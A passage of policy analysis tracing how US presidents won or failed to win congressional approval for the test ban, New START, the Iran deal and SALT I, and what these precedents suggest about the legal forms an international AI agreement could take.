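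Others, including some opponents of the treaty, blamed the White House. Owens, who thought the treaty deserved to fail, wrote that Clinton had not called Lott until it was too late. Clinton had appointed a coordinator to win Senate approval for NATO expansion in 1998, but he appointed none for the test ban. His main lobbying effort began only after the Senate had set the date of the vote.

Bower finds the same neglect in the first attempt to pass the Chemical Weapons Convention, in 1996. The administration recovered from that failure because it could cancel the vote and run a better campaign the following year. It also had the support of the chemical industry, whereas no industry stood to lose sales if the Senate rejected the test ban.

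Most of the 51 senators who voted against the treaty had committed themselves before the hearings, which makes it hard to accept Lott's claim that the vote was only about the treaty's substance. But their doubts were real. Opponents objected above all that the ban was permanent and covered even the smallest tests. American negotiators had at first wanted a right to leave after ten years, but gave it up when other countries objected. Owens wrote that the treaty would have deserved to fail even if Clinton had campaigned hard for it.

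Thomas Graham, a former arms control negotiator, thought several months of hearings might have given the treaty a chance, but it would probably have been a small one. Even if Clinton had won all 45 Democrats and the 13 Republicans who had made no promise to Kyl, he would have had only 58 votes and needed nine senators to break their word. Better management would probably have spared him a public defeat, because an administration that knew about Kyl's count would not have wanted a vote in October. To win, the administration would have had to start talking to Republicans at least a year earlier, and perhaps negotiate a less absolute treaty.

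Public opinion made little difference. In a June 1999 poll, 82 percent of Americans supported the treaty, including 80 percent of Republicans. But few voters cared enough about nuclear testing to punish a senator over it.

### What happened to the treaty and to testing

Clinton announced within hours that the United States would still not conduct nuclear tests. Lott and Helms argued that the Senate's vote had freed the country from any duty to respect the treaty. Under long-standing practice, however, the president decides whether the country remains bound, as with SALT II. Madeleine Albright, the secretary of state, wrote to foreign governments on 18 October that the United States would continue to meet its obligations as a signatory.

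The treaty went back to the Foreign Relations Committee. General John Shalikashvili, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs, reviewed it for Clinton and recommended ratification in January 2001. The Heritage Foundation's *The Shalikashvili Report on the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* rejected his conclusions with much the same arguments as in 1999. The Senate has not voted on the treaty again.

The United States still kept to the treaty's main rule. A 1992 law had suspended American tests, but Spring noted that the law allowed testing to resume once another country had tested, as India and Pakistan did in 1998. Since then, the moratorium has depended mainly on the president. Cohen found in 2021 that Clinton, Bush, Barack Obama and Donald Trump all kept it, and that the laboratory directors had certified the arsenal every year since 1997. The decline in reliability that opponents predicted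 had not happened in more than 20 years.

The treaty has moved further from taking effect. In 2021, eight of the 44 countries had not ratified it: the United States, China, India, Pakistan, North Korea, Israel, Iran and Egypt. Russia had ratified it in 2000, but in November 2023 President Vladimir Putin signed a law withdrawing the ratification. Russian officials said this put their country in the same position as the United States, which had signed the treaty but not ratified it. They said Russia would not test unless the United States did.

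In the autumn of 2025 Trump told the Defense Department to begin nuclear weapons tests "on an equal basis" with other countries. *A Return to Nuclear Testing* (Lewis and Stein, 2025) pointed out that the Energy Department, not the Defense Department, tests warheads, and that it regularly does so without nuclear explosions. People disagreed about whether Trump meant nuclear explosions or missile tests, and later statements by the vice president and the defense secretary did not settle the question. Experts told Losey (2025, *Experts*) that if the United States resumed full tests, other countries would follow and could catch up with what the United States already knew.

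The old dispute about hidden tests has also returned. The US government says that China held a decoupled test at its Lop Nur site in June 2020, though *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) treats this as an allegation. On 30 September 2026 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains American warheads, set off conventional explosives in a Nevada tunnel to learn how to detect such tests better, in what it described as a non-nuclear experiment (NNSA, 2026).

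The United States cannot ask for an on-site inspection at Lop Nur, China's nuclear test site, because the treaty is not in force. The Senate's vote is only part of the reason, since China has not ratified the treaty either. Atwood and Winkie (2026) reported in *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* that in October 2026 the Trump administration was instead trying to arrange reciprocal visits to nuclear sites with China.

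## New START in 2010: consent and 85 billion dollars for nuclear weapons work

Barack Obama and the Russian president, Dmitry Medvedev, signed New START in Prague on 8 April 2010. It replaced the START treaty of 1991, which had expired four months earlier. The Senate consented in December by 71 votes to 26. By then Obama had promised to seek more than $85 billion over ten years for the laboratories and factories that maintain American warheads.

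Seven years earlier, the Senate had approved a similar treaty with Russia without a vote against it, and President George W. Bush had made no such promise.

### The Moscow Treaty of 2002

At first Bush did not want a treaty. In November 2001 he announced that the United States would cut its deployed long-range warheads from around 6,000 to between 1,700 and 2,200 over ten years. Woolf (2005), in *Nuclear Arms Control*, recounts that he offered to put this in writing but thought a handshake was enough. Vladimir Putin wanted a binding document, and so did the Senate. In March 2002 Joseph Biden and Jesse Helms, the senior Democrat and Republican on the Foreign Relations Committee, wrote to the White House that significant obligations on warheads had to be submitted to the Senate as a treaty. One official said their letter had helped change the administration's position.

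Putin got a treaty, but nearly all its terms were the ones Bush wanted. It contained no inspections, definitions or counting rules of its own. Each country could store warheads instead of destroying them, and could withdraw on three months' notice. They had until 31 December 2012, the day the treaty expired, to reach the limit. The United States did not plan to count the warheads that submarines under repair or bombers on conventional duty could carry. Woolf notes that including them would have brought the US total to nearly 4,000. *Negotiating Stability* (Cortino 2025) describes the treaty as something of a consolation prize for Russia after Bush withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty.

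In the Senate, the complaints came from Democrats who wanted a stricter treaty. John Kerry of Massachusetts called it "as flimsy a treaty as the Senate has ever considered" (Kucia, *Senate Endorses Nuclear Reductions Treaty; Duma Delays*). His amendment on verification lost 50 to 45. Biden voted against the amendment because he had promised the White House to oppose changes, in return for its support for two conditions and eight declarations. The critics still voted for the treaty, agreeing with Biden that its cuts were "better than nothing". The vote was 95 to 0 (U.S. Senate, *Roll Call Vote 108th Congress*, 2003).

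Kreps and colleagues take this as evidence that a hawkish president can get a treaty approved with few concessions to senators. But the Moscow Treaty also committed the United States to little beyond what Bush already planned, and the senators with the most doubts about it were doves, who were unlikely to vote against a reduction in nuclear weapons just because they thought it was too small. Obama's critics in 2010 thought his treaty went too far, or did not trust Russia to keep it, and they were willing to vote no.

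### What New START limited

New START allowed each country 1,550 deployed long-range warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and gave them seven years to reach those limits. It counted each bomber as one warhead, however many it could carry. Kreps and colleagues note that, for this reason, the Moscow Treaty's cuts were deeper by some counts. Neither treaty required either country to destroy a warhead. Susan Collins, a Maine Republican who voted for New START, called it "a modest arms control agreement" in the Congressional Record's *Amendment No. 4904, as Modified* (2010).

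The main difference was verification. New START required the two sides to exchange data and allowed up to 18 inspections a year. American inspectors had been unable to visit Russian nuclear bases since the old treaty expired in December 2009, and supporters argued that the United States was losing its ability to monitor Russia's weapons.

Opponents thought 18 inspections were too few. They also objected that the treaty did not cover tactical weapons, which have shorter ranges. A bipartisan commission had estimated that Russia had about 3,800 of these and the United States fewer than 500. Others feared that the treaty would restrict American missile defences.

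Some of the opposition was about Obama himself. His goal was a world without nuclear weapons, and Jeff Sessions, an Alabama Republican, said that someone with that philosophy would not negotiate effectively with Russia. Senators also trusted Russia less than they had under Bush, because it had invaded Georgia in 2008.

### The ten-year plan

NNSA, the agency responsible for American warheads, had old buildings, a few of them from the Manhattan Project. Its budget lost about 20 percent of its purchasing power between 2005 and 2010. In section 1251 of a defence law for fiscal year 2010, Congress required the president to submit a ten-year plan for nuclear weapons along with any new treaty. Obama sent the first version to Congress with New START in May 2010 and an update in November.

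| Date | What the administration proposed | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| February 2010 | NNSA weapons budget for fiscal 2011, up from $6.4 billion | $7.0 billion |
| May 2010 | Warheads and the weapons complex, over ten years | $80 billion |
| May 2010 | Missiles, submarines and bombers, over ten years | More than $100 billion |
| November 2010 | Increase for the weapons complex, fiscal 2012 to 2016 | $4.1 billion |
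| November 2010 | New ten-year total for the weapons complex | More than $85 billion |

The $85 billion was NNSA's entire weapons budget for ten years, and the agency would have received most of it without a treaty. In the Congressional Record's *Amendment No. 4892, as Modified* (2010), Kerry compares that total with an earlier ten-year figure of $70 billion. By that measure, the increase was about $15 billion, and Obama added roughly $5 billion of it after submitting the treaty.

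The separate $100 billion was mostly for systems the country already had. *New START and Nuclear Modernization* (Reif, 2010) quotes General Kevin Chilton, who commanded the nuclear forces, as saying that the money covered a new class of submarine but not a new bomber, land-based missile or cruise missile. The Pentagon was still studying those. The submarine accounted for about $29 billion.

NNSA's two most expensive projects were new buildings, a plutonium facility at Los Alamos in New Mexico and the Uranium Processing Facility at the Y-12 plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee. The White House's *November 2010 Update to the National Defense Authorization Act of FY2010* (2010) estimated that the plutonium building would cost $3.7 billion to $5.8 billion and the uranium building $4.2 billion to $6.5 billion. The ranges were wide because engineers had finished only about 45 percent of the designs, up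 from about 10 percent in the spring, when the administration made its first estimates.

### Kyl's demands and his refusal

The administration negotiated mainly with Jon Kyl, the Arizona senator who had organised the defeat of the test ban in 1999. By then he was the second-ranking Republican in the Senate, and his colleagues largely left him to negotiate a deal. Kreps and colleagues count at least 30 exchanges between Kyl and the administration from August 2009 to November 2010.

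Early in August 2010 the Foreign Relations Committee postponed its vote because only one Republican, Richard Lugar, had publicly promised to support the treaty. According to The Moscow Times' *U.S. Senator Sets Terms for Backing New START*, Kyl told reporters that the commitment he wanted could cost up to $10 billion more than Obama had offered, though he denied setting a price. He also wanted Congress to appropriate extra money and the administration to show him its future budgets. Sam Nunn had made a similar demand over SALT II.

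Obama met much of this. In September, Congress passed a stopgap law that held most of the government to the previous year's spending, but the administration got an exception for NNSA's weapons work. It also prepared its 2012 budget request early so that senators could see it. The committee approved the treaty that month, 14 to 4. In November, after Republicans had made large gains in the midterm elections, the administration offered the additional $4.1 billion. The Moscow Times' *Key U.S. Lawmaker Noncommittal New START* (2010) reported that Kyl called the proposal "a step in the right direction".

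On 16 November Kyl said he did not think the Senate could take up the treaty before the new Congress met in January, because of the Senate's other work and "complex and unresolved issues related to START and modernization". The administration published the larger plan the next day anyway. Later that month Kyl told the Associated Press (2010) that taxes and the budget were more urgent and that he was not being partisan.

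In the final debate, Kyl complained that a quarter of the $4.1 billion would go to pensions rather than weapons. The November update supports his claim, since it sets aside about $200 million a year for contractors' pension costs. He also objected that the administration had put off finishing the two buildings from 2020 until 2023 and 2024. This complaint was weaker, because the later dates were based on costs reaching the top of the range, and NNSA expected to be able to use both buildings by 2020.

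It is hard to tell whether any offer would have won Kyl's vote. He had long been interested in the weapons complex, though Arizona had none of its facilities. But he had opposed earlier arms control treaties, and his party, which had just won an election, had little reason to give Obama a victory. Kreps and colleagues point out that partisanship and hawkish convictions can produce the same behaviour.

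### Corker, Alexander and the appropriators' letters

Obama left the offer in place and looked for other Republicans who wanted it. He found Tennessee's senators, Bob Corker and Lamar Alexander. Corker sat on the Foreign Relations Committee and was more conservative than the pivotal senator, which made him a credible endorser. Alexander sat on the Appropriations Committee and was part of the Republican leadership.

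Both had toured the Y-12 plant with Kyl and said that modernization was a matter of national security. Tennessee also stood to gain a building worth several billion dollars. That made the package easier for them to support than for a senator with no such facility at home, though it does not show that either of them voted for the treaty because of it. Mike Enzi of Wyoming, whose state hosts a base for land-based missiles, voted no after failing to get a firm promise about how many missiles the country would keep.

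The best evidence of the bargain is an exchange of letters that Alexander had printed in the Congressional Record's *New START Treaty* (2010). On 16 December Alexander, fellow Republican Thad Cochran, and Democrats Daniel Inouye and Dianne Feinstein, all members of the Appropriations Committee, wrote to Obama. They supported the treaty and full funding for the November plan, and asked him to request that funding in his future budgets. Because NNSA is part of the Energy Department, they also asked him to treat its weapons work as defence spending if he limited non-defence budgets. They wanted an updated plan every year.

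Obama agreed on 20 December. He wrote that his administration would pursue the programmes "for as long as I am President", and that he would consider the weapons budget "on the same basis as defense spending". Alexander announced the next day that he would vote for the treaty. He said cutting warheads without modernizing the rest would leave the country with "a collection of wet matches".

In the letters, Obama promised to ask for the money, and the senators expected to lead the relevant committees promised to help provide it. Inouye and Feinstein, both Democrats, would probably have voted for the treaty anyway, but Republicans had reason to want their signatures, because Democrats could otherwise have cut the money once the treaty passed. But no House member signed, and the letters could not bind a later Congress or president.

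The Senate also wrote the bargain into its resolution of ratification. One condition, as printed in the Congressional Record, committed the United States to providing at least the resources in the ten-year plan. If Congress appropriated less, the president had 60 days to report on how to make up the shortfall and whether staying in the treaty was still in the national interest. Another condition required the president to certify that he intended to modernize or replace all three parts of the nuclear force: bombers, land-based missiles and submarines.

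Kyl proposed a further condition on the two new buildings. Kerry thought it was unnecessary and feared that rushing such complicated projects would waste money, but he accepted a softer version. It required the president to certify that he intended to speed up the designs "to the extent possible" and to request full funding once they were complete. Kyl still voted against the treaty, much as Helms had done in 1997.

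### Promises on missile defence and tactical weapons

The treaty contained little about missile defence. It barred both countries from converting long-range missile launchers into interceptor launchers, which American commanders did not want to do. But its preamble mentioned missile defence, and Russia declared when it signed that it might withdraw if American defences grew enough to threaten its nuclear forces.

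Obama answered these worries in a letter to the Senate's leaders on 18 December. He wrote that the treaty placed no limits on American missile defence programmes and that he would do everything he could to deploy all four phases of a planned system in Europe. The fourth phase would add interceptors that could help stop long-range missiles fired from Iran.

Corker, John McCain and Joseph Lieberman then sponsored an amendment requiring the president to certify this policy to the Senate and communicate it to Russia when the two countries exchanged instruments of ratification. Kerry accepted it because it described what the administration was already doing. Corker was so pleased with the package that he said he could call the treaty the "Missile Defense and Nuclear Modernization Act of 2010" (Congressional Record, 2010), but McCain still voted against it.

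Collins was concerned instead about Russia's advantage in tactical weapons, and wrote to the secretaries of state and defence on 3 December asking how they would deal with it. They replied that they would seek an agreement to reduce these weapons, but that Russia would probably refuse to negotiate unless New START took effect. The Senate also made it a condition of its consent that the United States seek talks within a year. Obama therefore secured Collins's vote with a letter and a commitment to seek talks, though she also welcomed the extra money for modernization.

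### Republican support from outside the Senate

The best-known former officials supported the president this time, whereas in 1999 six former defence secretaries had written to oppose the test ban. On 2 December five Republican former secretaries of state, including Henry Kissinger and Colin Powell, wrote in the Washington Post urging the Senate to approve New START. Condoleezza Rice, Bush's last secretary of state, also supported it. Former president George H. W. Bush, who had signed the first START treaty, endorsed it in a one-sentence statement, which Collins read out.

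The serving military leaders agreed, including the chairman of the Joint Chiefs and the head of the Missile Defense Agency, who could speak with authority on missile defence, the issue that worried many Republicans. Robert Gates, the defence secretary, whom George W. Bush had first appointed, also agreed.

These endorsements made it easier for a minority of Republican senators to break with their leaders, though most were not persuaded. Collins said she had consulted Brent Scowcroft, George H. W. Bush's national security adviser. Alexander listed the support of the former secretaries of state among his reasons for voting yes.

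### A vote before the new Congress

Obama wanted the Senate to vote after the November elections but before the newly elected senators took their seats in January. The Washington Times (2010) reported that the Democratic caucus would fall from 59 members to 53. It had already lost one by the time of the vote, because Mark Kirk, a Republican, had taken Obama's old seat in Illinois.

All 58 remaining members of the caucus voted for the treaty on 22 December, as did 13 Republicans: Alexander, Corker, Cochran, Collins, Lugar, Robert Bennett, Scott Brown, Judd Gregg, Johnny Isakson, Mike Johanns, Lisa Murkowski, Olympia Snowe and George Voinovich. With three other Republicans absent, the treaty needed 65 votes, so at least seven had to come from Republicans.

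The treaty could well have failed if the Senate had delayed the vote until January. Three Republican supporters, Bennett, Gregg and Voinovich, were about to leave the Senate. The 53 Democrats and independents and the ten remaining Republican supporters would have provided only 63 votes, four short of the 67 needed with everyone present. Obama would have had to win over some of the new Republicans or change the minds of senators who voted no, and he might have had to offer more.

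Johanns, from Nebraska, was the only senator who voted against ending debate on 21 December and for the treaty the next day. Between the two votes, the Senate accepted the amendments on missile defence and the new buildings. That may have influenced him, but the roll calls don't record senators' reasons.

### Was the money a price for the treaty?

Kyl said that the weapons complex needed the money whether or not the Senate approved New START, and that all 16 experts who testified had spoken of the need to modernize. NNSA head Thomas D'Agostino agreed that the investment was essential "irrespective of whether or not the START treaty is ratified". The Federation of American Scientists' *Nuclear Plan Shows Cuts and Massive Investments* reports that the agency also believed a smaller stockpile would not allow a smaller or cheaper complex.

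The timing partly supports Kyl. Obama asked for the first large increase in February 2010, two months before he signed the treaty. The administration attributed the November increase to better information about costs, and it would have had to fund some of that increase, such as the pension payments, anyway.

But senators had linked the money to the treaty before Obama made that first request. In December 2009, 41 of them wrote to him that he needed to fund modernization, starting with his 2011 budget, as the United States considered the reductions in a new treaty. They had more than enough votes to block the treaty. The budget request that came before it may therefore have been an early concession to win their support.

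Corker told the Senate he was sure Obama would not have made these commitments without the treaty. The former secretaries of state wrote that funding had "become part of the negotiations in the ratification process". Gates told senators in June 2010 that he had spent four springs trying to get money for the weapons complex and that this was the first time he had a fair chance. Two of those attempts were under Bush, who wanted the money but had no treaty to offer Democrats in return.

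This suggests that the treaty and the funding each helped the other win approval. Scowcroft and Jake Garn, a former Republican senator, made this argument in an article that Reif quotes. New START gave Democrats who disliked nuclear weapons programmes a reason to fund them, and Republicans who disliked arms control a reason to vote for it. Some modernization would probably have happened without the treaty, but it would have been smaller, slower or less certain.

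### What the administration delivered

Funding began to fall short of the plan within a year. In August 2011 Congress and Obama agreed on the Budget Control Act, which capped defence and other spending. The promise to treat nuclear weapons spending like defence spending gave it less protection once defence faced cuts. For fiscal 2012 Congress gave NNSA's weapons programmes about $7.2 billion of the $7.6 billion Obama had requested. For 2013 Obama himself requested about $7.6 billion, less than the $7.9 billion in the plan.

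In the same 2013 request, Obama proposed delaying the plutonium building at Los Alamos by at least five years. The government cancelled it in 2014 and moved the work into existing buildings. Republicans accused him of breaking his word. He had departed from the November plan, which said the administration was committed to fully funding both buildings. Kyl's condition was little help, because it only required Obama to certify what he intended to do once the designs were complete.

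NNSA went ahead with the uranium building in Tennessee, but in 2012 the designers found that the equipment would not fit inside. NNSA redesigned it as a group of smaller buildings and in 2018 promised to finish them by the end of 2025 for no more than $6.5 billion. Its later estimates put the cost above $10 billion and completion in the 2030s. In a hearing on the 2011 budget, published by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2014), a senator had already asked whether NNSA could manage several projects of more than $3 billion each at once.

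Obama also dropped part of his promise on missile defence. In March 2013 his administration cancelled the fourth phase of the European system and announced 14 more interceptors in Alaska instead. Sessions had warned in the 2010 debate that the fourth phase was not yet under development and could not be ready before 2020, when Obama would be out of office. The promised talks on tactical weapons produced no agreement with Russia.

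Total spending did eventually pass what Obama had promised. Appropriations for NNSA's weapons programmes rose quickly from about 2016, first under Obama and then under Donald Trump. They reached about $12.5 billion in fiscal 2020, when the plan had projected at most $9.8 billion, and came to nearly $90 billion over the ten years. Senators who had wanted a larger nuclear weapons budget got one, although later presidents and Congresses had their own reasons for providing it. The two buildings, however, were not ready by the date some senators had wanted. If senators are offered similar promises for an AI treaty, they could cite this record and ask Congress to appropriate the money before they vote, as Kyl did in 2010.

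The country is also replacing its submarines, bombers and land-based missiles all at once, which the $100 billion estimate of 2010 did not cover. In 2024 the Pentagon put the cost of the new land-based missile alone at about $141 billion. American nuclear forces remain expensive despite the reductions in New START. The Congressional Budget Office estimated in April 2025 that they would cost $946 billion from 2025 to 2034, about five times the combined $185 billion in the 2010 plans. The comparison exaggerates the growth, because the newer estimate covers more programmes, allows for cost overruns and reflects 15 years of inflation.

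### Suspension and expiry

New START took effect on 5 February 2011 for ten years, and its text allowed one extension of up to five more. Joe Biden and Putin agreed to the full five years in early 2021, just before the treaty would have expired. Biden did not need another Senate vote, because the Senate had already consented to a treaty with this option.

Inspections, which had been one of the main arguments for approving the treaty, stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. On 21 February 2023, a year after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Putin suspended Russia's participation. Russia stopped sharing the data the treaty required but said it would stay within the limits on warheads, missiles and bombers. The United States then withheld most of its own data, though the treaty still limited both arsenals.

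In September 2025 Putin offered to keep to New START's limits for a year after the treaty ended if the United States did the same. The two governments had not formally agreed to this when the treaty expired on 5 February 2026, and the uranium facility in Tennessee was still under construction.

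## The Iran nuclear deal of 2015 and other agreements made without a two-thirds vote

Five years after the vote on New START, Obama made another nuclear agreement without asking the Senate to consent. In July 2015 the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia, China and the European Union agreed with Iran on the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, usually called the Iran nuclear deal. Iran would shrink its nuclear programme and accept closer inspection, and in return the others would lift the sanctions they had imposed over it.

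Iran agreed to give up two thirds of its about 19,000 centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. It also shipped 98 percent of its enriched uranium abroad and filled the core of a reactor with concrete, according to Just Security's *Time to Repeal INARA and Move Forward with the Iran MoU* (2026). American negotiators wanted Iran to need at least a year to produce enough material for a bomb, instead of about two months.

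### Why Obama did not ask for a treaty

John Kerry, who had steered New START through the Senate, was secretary of state by 2015. When a House committee asked him that July why the Iran deal was not a treaty, he replied, "because you can't pass a treaty anymore". Groves (2015) quotes this answer in *What John Kerry Gets Wrong About the Senate* and objects that expediency is a poor reason to avoid the Senate.

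Kerry had some grounds for saying this. Obama had already tried and failed to win the Senate's consent to the Law of the Sea Convention, even though business and military leaders supported it. By 2015 Republicans held 54 of the 100 seats, so a treaty with Iran would have needed at least 21 Republican votes.

The Obama administration made the deal a political commitment, which is not binding under international law. The State Department told a congressman in November 2015 that the deal was "not a treaty or an executive agreement, and is not a signed document". Weybrecht (2015), in *State Department Affirms That Iran Deal Is Only a Political Commitment*, explains that Obama could keep his side of the deal without any new law because Congress had given the president power to waive the sanctions it had written into law.

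The waivers only suspended the sanctions, and Congress would have to vote to repeal the sanctions themselves. Jack Lew, the treasury secretary, said at a House hearing on 28 July that repeal was probably eight or more years away. At the same hearing, Kerry accepted that the deal would not override sanctions that Florida and other states had passed, because it was not a treaty and so not part of the supreme law of the land. The administration could only urge the states not to interfere.

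### The letter from 47 senators

Republicans had attacked the form of the deal before there was a text. In March 2015, 47 Republican senators signed an open letter to Iran's leaders, organised by Tom Cotton, a new senator from Arkansas. In the letter, which Cotton's office published in *Cotton and 46 Fellow Senators to Send Open Letter*, they warned that the next president could revoke "with the stroke of a pen" an agreement Congress had not approved. They also pointed out that Obama would leave office in January 2017, while most of them would stay much longer.

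Since 34 senators can block a treaty, the 47 signatures on Cotton's letter support Kerry's view that he could not have passed one. The Iran Primer's *GOP Letter on Iran* names the seven Republicans who did not sign: Lamar Alexander, Susan Collins, Bob Corker, Dan Coats, Jeff Flake, Lisa Murkowski and Thad Cochran. Only six of the 13 Republicans who had voted for New START were still in the Senate. Five of them were among the seven who did not sign, and the sixth, Johnny Isakson, signed.

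### A review act that reversed the arithmetic

Corker, who now chaired the Foreign Relations Committee, preferred to give Congress a formal say and sponsored the Iran Nuclear Agreement Review Act. The Senate passed it by 98 votes to 1, and Obama signed it in May 2015. The Congressional Research Service's *Possible U.S.-Iran Agreement* (2026) describes how the act works. The president must send Congress any agreement related to Iran's nuclear programme within five days, whether or not it is legally binding. Congress then has 30 days to review it, and during that time the president may not lift sanctions that Congress has written into law. For the 2015 deal, which arrived in the summer, the review period was 60 days.

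Congress could approve the deal, disapprove it or do nothing, in which case the president could go ahead. If Congress passed a resolution of disapproval, the deal would still exist, but the president could not waive the sanctions, and Kerry told the House that this would kill the deal.

Like any other bill, a resolution of disapproval needed 60 votes in the Senate to end debate. The president could then veto it, and Congress would need two thirds of the votes in each house to override the veto. So although a treaty needs 67 senators in favour, Obama could save the Iran deal with 41 who would block a vote on disapproval, or 34 who would uphold a veto. He could find that many among Democrats, so he did not need to offer Republicans anything like the weapons funding he had promised for New START.

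On 10 September the Senate voted 58 to 42 to end debate, two votes short of the 60 needed (Werner and Riechmann, 2015, *Iran nuclear deal survives after Democrats block disapproval vote*). Every Republican voted to end debate. So did the Democrats Bob Menendez, Ben Cardin, Chuck Schumer and Joe Manchin (Siegel, 2015, *Senate Democrats Block Vote to Reject Iran Nuclear Deal, Handing Obama Victory*). A second attempt failed the following week. The Republican leader, Mitch McConnell, then proposed keeping the sanctions until Iran released four American prisoners and recognised Israel, and Democrats blocked that too.

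In the House, which has no filibuster, Republicans brought up a bill to approve the deal so that they could vote it down, and the bill failed by 269 votes to 162. The deal went into effect even though a majority in each house opposed it.

Some House Republicans argued that the review period had never begun. The act required the president to submit every side agreement, and Iran had made a separate arrangement with the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN body that inspects nuclear sites, about its past weapons research. Ron DeSantis, then a Florida congressman, asked Kerry how the review period could have begun without that document. Kerry said the United States did not have a copy and could only brief Congress on its contents.

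### Trump's exit in 2018 and his own agreement in 2026

At the July hearing, a Florida Democrat asked Kerry whether a future president could refuse to abide by the deal. Kerry said "Absolutely," but he thought none would choose to if the deal was working. Inspectors confirmed in January 2016 that Iran had taken the first steps, and the United States and the European Union suspended their sanctions.

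Trump ended American participation on 8 May 2018, although Iran was still complying. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath of US Withdrawal from the Iran Agreement* (2018) notes that he did so with a presidential memorandum. He needed nothing more because, as the Congressional Research Service's *Withdrawal from the Iran Nuclear Deal* explains, the law that let Obama waive the sanctions also let Trump bring them back. Iran later enriched uranium to much higher levels than before.

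*Elements of Its Own Demise* (2019) argues that Obama contributed to this failure by choosing a political commitment over an agreement approved by Congress. That choice did make the deal easy to leave, but with only 42 senators supporting him, he would have fallen about 25 votes short on a treaty and could not have passed an ordinary law either. Realistically, he could choose between a deal that the next president could abandon and no deal, unless Iran had accepted terms strict enough to win over many Republicans. Kerry insisted that Iran would not resume negotiations.

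The review act has no expiry date, so it applied to Trump in June 2026, when he signed a memorandum of understanding to end a war with Iran that had begun that February. Iran promised to keep its nuclear programme as it was while the two countries negotiated, and the United States promised to start waiving oil sanctions at once. Several Republicans asked for a say. Bill Cassidy of Louisiana told Semafor that a future nuclear agreement should go to the Senate as a treaty, as his party had demanded of Obama (*Republicans and Democrats unite*).

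Trump sent the memorandum to Congress on 18 June, and the Treasury paused sanctions on Iranian oil four days later, without waiting 30 days. Small Wars Journal's *Why Hasn’t the Trump Administration Complied with the Law* (2026), by two former State Department lawyers, says the administration also seems not to have supplied the side letters, verification report and certification the act requires. The administration appeared to rely on an unpublished Justice Department opinion. The memorandum froze Iran's nuclear programme during negotiations, which weakens the possible argument that a promise to negotiate about the programme is too vague to count as an agreement about it.

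The dispute soon became much less urgent because the ceasefire collapsed about four weeks after the signing, according to Takeyh in *Trump's Iran Deal May Be Over*. Congress could write a similar review act for AI agreements, but Congress would have to be willing to enforce it against a president of the majority's own party.

### SALT I and the arms control statute

Nixon also avoided a two-thirds vote on the 1972 Interim Agreement on missile launchers. He submitted the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which had no end date, to the Senate for a two-thirds vote. But the Interim Agreement lasted only five years, and both houses approved it by joint resolution, which becomes law the same way a bill does.

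The Senate approved both the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and the Interim Agreement with the Soviet Union almost unanimously in 1972, and Nixon was not trying to avoid the Senate by submitting the second as a joint resolution. Senators can attach terms to a joint resolution, as they do to a resolution of ratification, and Senator Henry Jackson's amendment on equal limits became part of this one. Unlike Obama's deal with Iran, the Interim Agreement was binding and had the support of Congress.

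Nixon could not have made the Interim Agreement alone, because the 1961 arms control law required a treaty or further legislation for limits on American armaments. The present U.S. Code applies this requirement only to "militarily significant" limits, but an earlier wording covered even minor ones. The Interim Agreement restricted American missile launchers, so it clearly needed a treaty or legislation. The Iran deal did not, because it restricted Iran's programme and, on the American side, only sanctions.

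The Justice Department concluded that Congress may pass legislation authorising the president to make an agreement that substantially changes the country's obligations under an earlier treaty, including one on arms control. Senators, by contrast, declared in 1997 that they would consider major arms agreements only as treaties, but this did not change the 1961 law, which still accepts either a treaty or legislation.

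How the 1961 law would apply to an AI agreement depends on what the agreement limits. A promise to keep AI out of certain weapons would limit armaments. A ceiling on the size of commercial training runs would mainly limit private companies. But the armed forces buy much of their AI from those companies, so an opponent could argue that the ceiling's effect was militarily significant. A president who wanted a binding ceiling would need Congress anyway, because the ceiling would impose requirements on private companies.

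### Seven fewer senators, and the House

Cotton's letter was right that a congressional-executive agreement "effectively means a three-fifths vote in the Senate". The bill approving it needs a simple majority to pass, but 60 votes to end debate. If all 100 senators vote, a treaty needs 67 votes, seven more than this route. The gap narrows when senators are absent, because a treaty needs two thirds of those present, while ending debate on a bill takes three fifths of the whole Senate. With 90 senators voting, a treaty also needs 60.

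Requiring 60 votes instead of 67 would not have changed most of the outcomes since 1963. The treaties that passed got more than 67 votes, and the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, which got 48, would have failed either way. The lower threshold might have mattered for SALT II, since Edward Rowny estimated 55 votes for it and Carter hoped for 67.

New START shows why the House matters. In January 2011 it would have had about 63 supporters in the Senate, too few to approve a treaty but enough to end debate on a law. However, Republicans controlled the House by then and could have refused to hold a vote on the law.

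Even with a strict AI treaty, a president would need the House's support, because applying the limits to companies would take a separate law, as it did with the Chemical Weapons Convention. The treaty route would therefore require 67 senators to consent to the treaty, then 60 senators and a House majority to pass the law. A congressional-executive agreement could combine the approval and the law in one bill, which would also avoid a long gap between them.

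Congress can also make approval easier in advance. Jonas and Davidson (2022) distinguish agreements that Congress endorses after the president makes them from those it authorises beforehand. For trade agreements, Congress has at times passed laws that set the president's negotiating goals and guaranteed a vote without a filibuster or amendments. It could do the same for AI, although that law would probably need 60 senators too. A majority of the Senate could abolish the 60-vote requirement, whereas changing the two-thirds rule for treaties would take a constitutional amendment.

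### Which form could carry an AI agreement

The right form depends on what the United States would have to do. The main possibilities are these:

| AI commitment | Possible form | Approval needed |
|---|---|---|
| Hold regular talks or share incident reports | Political commitment | None |
| Limit exports of chips or models | Political commitment, carried out under existing export controls | Usually none |
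| Limit American military AI in a binding and significant way | Treaty or congressional-executive agreement | 67 senators, or both houses |
| Cap companies' training runs and admit foreign inspectors | Treaty with a separate law, or congressional-executive agreement | 67 senators and then both houses, or both houses once |

Talks and incident reports are the easiest to arrange without a two-thirds vote. The government can share what it already knows, although it might need a law to make companies report more. Congress would still hear about a binding agreement, because the Case Act of 1972 requires the secretary of state to submit international agreements to it, as Semafor notes.

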